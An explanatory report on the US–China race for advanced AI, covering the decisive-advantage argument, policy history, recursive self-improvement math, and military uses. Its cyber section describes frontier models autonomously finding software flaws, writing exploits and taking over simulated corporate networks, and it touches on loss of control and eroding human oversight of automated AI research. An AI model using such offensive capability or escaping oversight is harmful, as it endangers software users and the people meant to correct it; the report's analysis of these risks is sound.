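# Great-power competition over advanced AI and whether democracies should hold the lead

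## The argument for getting there first, and where it came from

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials, company executives and analysts describe their relationship as a race. The argument behind that word is roughly that AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work may arrive within years, and that the first state to build it could pull ahead of all others in science, wealth and weapons, perhaps permanently. China also wants that lead, the argument continues, and the world would be freer and safer if an elected government held it instead of the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, the United States and its allies should get there first and accept some extra danger from moving fast, because losing would be worse.

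The argument uses several terms that need defining. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans in every field. (The Trump administration also uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, a much broader category.) A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running such models takes *compute*, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. American and allied companies make the best of those chips, so American policy has relied heavily on *export controls*, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology abroad. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct.

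In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". That is a very high bar. Mateusz, a researcher who critiqued the race argument in 2025 for the group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted there.

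### Five premises

Advocates usually present the argument whole. It is easier to judge in parts:

1. AI powerful enough to reorder world politics is within reach.
2. Whoever has it first can gain a lasting, perhaps decisive, advantage.
3. A rival state is pursuing it.
4. The world is better off if a democracy holds the advantage.
5. Hurrying costs less in safety than losing would.

A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. On timing, Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow and use more data and compute. If that holds, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical. Someone who agrees with the company leaders may still doubt the premise about advantage. Electricity changed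 the world, but the first country to electrify did not come to dominate the others. And if no rival is pursuing superintelligence, the United States has no one to race against, and rushing might create the competitor it wanted to beat.

The premise about safety comes in two versions, which need different evidence. The blunt version is that getting there first is worth the danger. In *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Axios asked Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, about loss of control. Kuiken answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That is a view about who should hold the system, and it doesn't address whether anyone could control it. Kuiken did go on to grant that there were risks to confront.

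A subtler version of the argument is that a lead gives developers time to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Suppose developers need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can trust a new system. A country two years ahead could pause and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause. On this view, moving fast now makes it possible to slow down later. The argument works only if the lead grows large enough and the country holding it then agrees to use it for a pause.

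A strategist in Beijing could accept four of the five premises, changing only the rival in the third to the United States and citing published American recommendations as proof. The technology and the prize are the same, since, as Mateusz notes, the AI that China would need for a decisive advantage would presumably not differ much from the AI that America would need. The strategist could also be just as ready to accept risk. Only the premise about democracy favors one side, and a Chinese official who rejected it could substitute a preference for China's own system and conclude that China should get there first.

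Mateusz therefore also requires that racing remain the best option after the rival reacts, a test that advocates often skip. The United States could beat China in such a race and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

### What counts as leading

People who say that America must lead in AI may mean that it should have the best model, the most widely used AI, or the power to set the rules. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration issued in July 2025, calls for all three. It calls for the most powerful systems in the world, leadership in the "creative and transformative application" of them, and the spread of American systems, hardware and standards to other countries. Its opening, reprinted with comments in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy* (2025), ties use to rules: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

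In its paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and "resilience", by which it means political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first, but allows that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster and selling them cheaply around the world. It also warns that the word "race", which it uses elsewhere in the paper, can mislead, because there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. That is somewhat at odds with the idea of a decisive advantage, which would be such a line. The company asks for something more modest in form, a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities, though it does want to "lock in" that lead.

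The choice of meaning matters for chip export policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Selling American chips to Chinese companies can count as winning if the goal is wide use, but if the goal is to have the best model, the same sale gives China its scarcest input. The second premise concerns having the best model far more than market share.

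### How the argument reached policy

Bostrom's idea and the American fear of Chinese AI began separately. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, dates the fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. People in American technology and defence noticed at once. For some years, though, those who spoke of a "race" mostly meant ordinary economic and military rivalry, or didn't specify what they meant.

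The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, belongs to that period. In 2021 it urged the government, in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Its main argument was that the country with the most resilient and productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. NSCAI's *Final Report* rejected the comparison with the race to the moon because AI is not a single breakthrough. Four years later, the Action Plan cited the space race as an example of what America should do again.

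US policy became more ambitious in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the "force multipliers" among technologies. He said the United States had been content to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" on advanced chips but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Three weeks later the Biden administration imposed its first sweeping chip controls, which aimed to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023). Sullivan based his case on how many other technologies depend on chips, which doesn't require a belief in AGI. Transformer reports that worry about AGI was nonetheless part of the motive inside the administration. It also reports that after the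 release of ChatGPT that November, the ideas spread among officials that AGI was close, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's idea had thus become part of official thinking about the rivalry with China.

Mateusz places the rise of the full argument in 2024 and credits two essays. Aschenbrenner's, published in June, contains all five premises, including the claim that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete military dominance. But its premise about the rival is conditional. Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and proposed planning on the assumption that it would. In October, *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures a lead and offers other countries a share of the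 benefits for joining. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan would harm American security whatever one's politics. Tegmark denied the fifth premise in its strongest form, calling the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes it.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), on which Kuiken sits, gave the argument official backing. Its first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, the Pentagon's highest priority rating for orders. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. It defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest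 human minds at every task". The second part of that definition describes superintelligence, and whether the goal is near depends a good deal on which part is meant.

The argument's weak point was its premise about China. Mateusz relates that the journalist Garrison Lovely found the commission had cited no evidence that China's government intended to build AGI for a decisive advantage. Kuiken's account in the interview with Axios fits that criticism. Kuiken recalled telling the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for warning. That may be prudent, but it is still an assumption, as it was in Aschenbrenner's essay, and a lack of evidence could not overturn it.

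The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the NSCAI closed and that hosted Sullivan's 2022 speech, did try to supply evidence. Its January 2025 memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, named two Chinese institutes that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also cited Xi Jinping's statements about leading the world in AI by 2030. The institutes do exist to build AGI, but two research institutes do not amount to a crash programme, and Transformer notes that Zhu Songchun, who heads the second, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI.

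The memo's proposals went further than the commission's. It proposed several parallel "moonshots", including an AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region under a general officer, and a six-month steering committee modeled on the 1940 body that drove work on radar and the atomic bomb. It recommended that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries had turned into weapons against the United States. It promised American "dominance for the next century" but also recommended international cooperation on norms for AGI security. The Special Competitive Studies Project cited a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and an article by its own president, Ylli Bajraktari, to support its forecast that the next level of AGI would arrive within the year.

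The Action Plan of July 2025 kept the earlier language but changed some of the substance. Its first line puts the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Several officials connected with it did not believe that AGI was close, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction". The plan focused on removing regulation, building infrastructure and exporting American technology, and also called for tighter enforcement of chip controls.

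### Who carried it, and what they stood to gain

Transformer's article gives the fullest account of the interests behind this history and argues that Silicon Valley has overstated the race. It describes companies invoking China both to hold off regulation and to win public money. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators, who were questioning him about misuse of Facebook data, that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Palantir and Scale AI both pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. According to a *New Yorker* report that the article cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese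 "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official came to think the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Members of the advisory bodies also had ties to industry. The NSCAI's members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies sell the cloud computing that a national AI effort would buy. Jacob Helberg, one of the twelve who voted for the Manhattan Project proposal, was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, according to Transformer, and later joined the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner's page at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (2024) describes him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. Transformer puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

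Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, also played a part. It funded two of the research centres whose people and ideas shaped the Biden administration's approach, and it has close links with Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses. So this criticism of the race story and some of the story's early support have the same funder.

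None of this shows that any of the five premises is false, and the article grants that some advocates are sincere. The companies' interests also differ, and each asks for the version of victory that would help its own business. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and wants the government to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

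## How a small lead in AI could grow

Most technological leads fade, because rivals copy the product or work it out for themselves. The belief that a lead in AI would last rests mainly on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that an explosion is certain, because research can get harder faster than the researchers get better.

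Researchers at an AI company look for better algorithms, data and training methods. As AI takes over more of their tasks, the company gets through more research each month. That research yields software that gets more capability from the same chips. The company uses it to train a better model, then runs many copies of that model to do the next round of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, focuses on software because a company can use a new algorithm almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. It calculates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

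### When the loop speeds up

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1 it accelerates, and below 1 it slows down.

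If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1 − 1/r). With r at 1.9, every doubling takes about 28% less time than the one before. With r at 1.2 the reduction is only 11%, and with r at 0.8 each doubling takes 19% longer. For any r above 1, the intervals shrink enough that the equations give infinitely many doublings in a finite time. With r at 1.9 and a first doubling of four months, the whole series would take a little more than fourteen months. No physical process behaves like that, so some limit outside the equations must eventually stop it. The effect on a race depends on how far progress gets before then.

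Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

These estimates are shaky. The usual method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. But some algorithms help only in very large training runs, and companies have made their runs larger every year. Past figures may therefore attribute to algorithms gains that came partly from extra chips, which would be in short supply during a software-only explosion. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the correction with invented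 numbers, in which an apparent threefold gain in a year shrinks to 2.5-fold when training compute stays at the previous year's level. Davidson thinks the real correction is also small, but has to guess at how companies measure their progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the wide disagreement among experts to flawed data and models, and calls for experiments to settle it.

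### What six months is worth

A lead of a fixed number of months becomes a larger lead in capability as AI progress accelerates. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T months and a follower reaches each level six months later. The leader's capability doubles 6/T times in six months, so it is 2^(6/T) times the follower's. The table gives this ratio for several values of T, and also for a follower two months behind.

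| Capability doubles every | Ratio at six months' delay | Ratio at two months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4 |

The second and third rows use measured rates. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. That length used to double every seven months. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year by METR's update for 2026, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post's forecast was that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

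Leaks shorten the follower's delay. When capability doubles every three months, leaks that cut the delay from six months to two reduce the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's from 4 to about 1.6. If progress then becomes three times as fast, so that capability doubles every month, a two-month delay brings the ratio back to 4, and a larger speed-up pushes it higher. The ratio is only as meaningful as the capability it measures, since a model that can handle tasks four times as long doesn't give its owner four times the power.

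### How much of the research AI did in 2026

The estimates of r apply to a world in which AI does all the research. No company had reached that point in 2026, but AI's share of the work was rising quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

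Writing code faster doesn't guarantee better models sooner, so evidence about the models themselves is more telling. METR examined Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).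 Anthropic also sells these models, so a finding that they speed up research helps its business.

Two other explanations give AI less credit for the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by trial and reward to reason through problems. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 looks similar, so it may have come from the same technique, adopted a year later. On that reading, OpenAI doubled its pace and another company still caught up and passed it, as has usually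 happened with technological leads.

In September, before METR published its findings, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that lets researchers compare models over time. By their calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each one-point gain raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that the actual figure since coding agents arrived was 9% and rising. This estimate is compatible with an r above 1 because it describes research in which people still do much of the work.

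In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates had typically been higher. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

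Those statements have conflicting implications for anyone trying to keep a lead. If algorithms matter most, then much of the lead is know-how, which a rival could learn or steal without importing chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew that conclusion the next day, worrying that modest, unsupervised computing clusters might soon be enough to build dangerous models. (A reply noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.) But the operations that went into a finished model don't include the experiments that came before it. A rival who obtains today's algorithms can train today's model, but would also need compute for research to find next year's algorithms.

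Forecasts of when AI could take over AI research entirely vary widely. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel, a podcaster, had until recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but changed position after AI went in about three years from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. AI still rarely invents new fields of mathematics or asks deep questions, as the philosopher Toby Ord has argued. Patel replies that AI companies can do without those abilities, because what they need is someone to try thousands of small ideas and keep those that make training cheaper, which AI is already good at.

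The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A 20% chance makes an explosion before 2029 unlikely, but it is still too high for a government to ignore.

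### What holds the leader back

More research labour by itself speeds up AI progress surprisingly little. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's doubling in the pace of progress. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have grown four- to ninefold, the square of the gain in software. Because the easier ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, Cotra estimates that AI had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive to make progress twice as fast. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

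No one knows how much limited compute will slow AI progress from here. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more research labour can substitute for compute. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. The answer depends on how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what works from small tests, a growing number of AI researchers can keep doing useful work on existing chips. But if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues' reading of the limited data.

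Some steps also take time. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and a company that has to wait for one before each improvement cannot double its capability every month, however many AI researchers it has. It can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much capability this can add.

The gains may also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that gets better at AI research from AI that gets better at everything else. An AI researcher can test a change to a program and learn from the result in minutes. Biology experiments are slow and expensive, and weapons trials presumably are too. A country could therefore be far ahead in automated AI research but only slightly ahead in the fields where it hoped to use it.

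### What lets the follower catch up

The leading bloc can use AI to speed up its own research, but leaks help the follower catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, models both effects in one equation for the gap in AI quality between two competing blocs. A single coefficient determines whether the gap tends to close or widen. When it is negative, copying and catch-up outweigh the leader's advantage, and the gap tends to shrink. A value of −0.14 a year, for example, halves the gap about every five years. When it is positive, the leader's better AI extends the lead faster than knowledge spreads, and the larger the gap, the faster it grows. Sytsma used a wide range of values because nobody has measured the right one.

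Publishing research is the oldest way for a leading laboratory's advances to reach its rivals. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Any laboratory could have used both. Their models were far smaller than frontier models, so the figures may not apply to large ones. The leading companies have also grown more secretive. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that even a description of its methods would help a rival.

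Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. They remember which experiments failed, and that can save the new employer months. Less knowledge could spread this way as AI does more of the work. Chan and colleagues fear that people will lose the expertise to oversee AI research, and researchers who no longer understand the work would have less knowledge to take to a new employer.

Theft becomes more valuable for the same reason. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. If the model can do AI research, the thief also gains a research staff, though its size is limited by the thief's own chips. But the copy goes out of date. If the leader's capability doubles every three months, a copy stolen three months ago is half as capable as the leader's current model, unless the thief has improved it or stolen another.

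*Distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers some of the stronger model's ability cheaply and without a break-in. It requires access to the stronger model, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best model for its own researchers. But a company that does this loses income that would have paid for more chips, and some of the experience that comes from wide use. That experience is part of a second route to a growing lead in Sytsma's equations, in which wide use of AI produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI is used more widely. This can widen the lead faster than the spread of knowledge narrows it, even when AI does none of the research.

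### When a lead of months would last

For self-improvement to turn a lead of months into one that rivals could not overcome, AI would have to do nearly all of the research, including the parts hardest to automate. r would have to stay above 1 through many doublings, even though the stock of chips would hardly grow in that time. Either small experiments would have to be informative enough, or the leader's chips plentiful enough, for the research to continue. The leader would also have to keep its weights and methods secret throughout, while huge numbers of AI agents worked with them. Evidence from 2026 makes the first condition look much closer to being met than it did a year earlier, but has little bearing on the others.

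Even if all of these conditions held, a follower on the same path would go through the same acceleration six months later. In the meantime, the ratio between the two countries' capabilities could become enormous, but the delay would still be six months. If the leader's progress then levelled off for any reason, the follower would catch up six months later. The delay grows only if the follower moves through the same stages more slowly, most likely because it has too few chips. A follower at half the leader's speed falls another month behind every two months. Sytsma adds that if catching up gets easier the further behind a country is, as copying often does, a runaway gap eventually settles at a very large but finite size.

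If a rival has enough chips to follow at full speed, the leader would have to use its lead of a few months to stop that rival or to gain something the rival could not undo by catching up later.

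## How a lead could become military and economic power

A government that is a few months ahead in AI has better software than its rivals. To turn that into power, it has to use the software, for example to attack a rival's computer networks, design weapons, search for hidden missiles or strengthen its own economy. Some of these uses need little besides AI, but others also need factories, tests and trained people, and a lead of a few months could end before they produce results.

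Leads in AI can produce different amounts of power. A *useful* advantage helps a state in particular contests, for instance by improving its intelligence gathering. A *dominant* advantage lets it win most contests, although a rival can still hurt it badly enough to resist on matters of survival. The United States has something like this over Russia today. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet Russia's nuclear weapons limit how hard Washington can push. A *decisive* advantage, in Nick Bostrom's sense, would remove that limit.

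### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known argument that superintelligence would be decisive. The argument is that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, which could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would then take over physical work and build more robot factories. The economy might grow by tens of percent a year and turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

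Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because the leader would make decades of ordinary progress in that time. If the intelligence explosion were fast, a lead of months might be enough.

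Aschenbrenner argues that nuclear weapons would not protect a country that fell behind. The leader could use better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, secretly send millions of mouse-sized drones across the border to sabotage nuclear forces, and use robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. It could then destroy a rival's military power without heavy losses of its own.

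The Gulf War supports the claim that a large lead in fielded weapons can make a state dominant over a weaker, non-nuclear one. The coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the new technology did so well because poorly trained Iraqi troops made mistakes that it could exploit, and that a more skilled enemy would have suffered much lighter losses. Aschenbrenner mostly asserts the other two steps, from AI research to fielded weapons and from there to a safe victory over a nuclear power.

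### Cyber operations

Of the ways to use an AI lead, cyber operations require the least besides the AI itself. An attacker needs a flaw in the target's software, an *exploit* (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) and access to the right network. A frontier model can find flaws and write exploits in hours, and this work doesn't require building a factory.

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and offered only to selected companies and software developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand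 runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000 in total.

The bigger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best public model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it to work overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

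Anthropic sells Claude Mythos Preview, so outside tests of it matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also told the model to take over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second simulation, which includes industrial equipment, in three of ten. However, nobody was defending either network, and the model already had access when it started. A military headquarters would be a much harder target, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

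Analysts also disagree about how much of this was new. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the launch a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and partly supports him. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, but its gain in finding flaws was less clear. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

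Defenders got the model first, through Project Glasswing. According to Epoch AI, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, though a surge in spending may explain part of the rise. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

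Elsewhere, repairs lagged far behind discoveries. Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck found that developers had fixed only 0.8% of the flaws on Anthropic's list, and that reports of fewer than 10% had reached the people who maintain the software. Someone had to confirm each flaw, contact the maintainers, and write and distribute a repair. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favor defenders eventually, because they can fix code before releasing it, but expect a turbulent period first.

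During that period, one company held a list of thousands of serious, unrepaired software flaws. Such a list would have given a government a very useful advantage in espionage and sabotage. But American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software, so a government that keeps a flaw secret in order to attack through it leaves its own country exposed, while publishing a repair protects the rival too.

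The lead was short. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. By summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on the simulated corporate network, The Decoder noted. Chinese developers were somewhat further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Neither of the two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had matched Mythos Preview, and it was unclear whether the next open models would make a similar jump.

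A lead of that length can still have lasting effects, because intruders who get into a network may stay there after its owner repairs the flaw they used. But no result in these tests comes close to shutting down whole militaries, which Aschenbrenner suggests superhuman hacking could do. To do that, an attacker would have to disable many separate, defended systems at about the same time, keep them disabled, and have forces ready to take advantage.

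### New weapons and autonomous forces

In weapons research, AI supplies designs, simulations and software. The state still has to test prototypes, build production lines, buy materials and train people. Sytsma gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Weapons plants differ, but those figures suggest why a state could make a large advance in weapons design without soon having much better weapons.

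Suppose a new weapon takes fifteen years, ten for design and five for testing, construction and training. AI that made design ten times faster would cut the total to six years. AI that made design a hundred times faster would cut it only to about five years and one month, because the other steps would still take five years. A rival that reached the same AI six months later would field the same weapon about six months later, provided it could build as quickly.

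Aschenbrenner answers that AI would speed up construction too, because robots would build the factories. That could shorten every stage, but existing factories would have to make the first robots, and people would have to supply those factories with energy, metals and parts until robots could take over. A country with the best models and a small industrial base might therefore wait longer for its robot army than one with slightly worse models and more factories.

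Countries that already have the hardware could field autonomous forces sooner. They can install a better control program across a drone fleet in a day. The program might let one operator direct hundreds of drones, or let the drones keep operating when an enemy jams their radio links. These countries still need aircraft, batteries, munitions and secure communications, plus commanders who know when to trust the system. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so another country might have the best software but fewer drones to run it on. Enemies also adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have repeatedly found ways to jam, trap or shoot down new kinds of drones within months.

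There is a good case that AI will be useful in this field, and a reasonable case that a long lead combined with strong industry could bring dominance. Whether a short lead could do the same depends on how quickly AI learns to speed up physical production, which nobody has measured.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on the *second strike*, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describes three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy all the other side's weapons at once, disable the communications that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop the missiles.

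The hardest weapons to destroy are on submarines. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which currents and temperature layers distort. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have collided with each other underwater. Navies are still making their submarines quieter, and shipping adds more background noise to the oceans every year.

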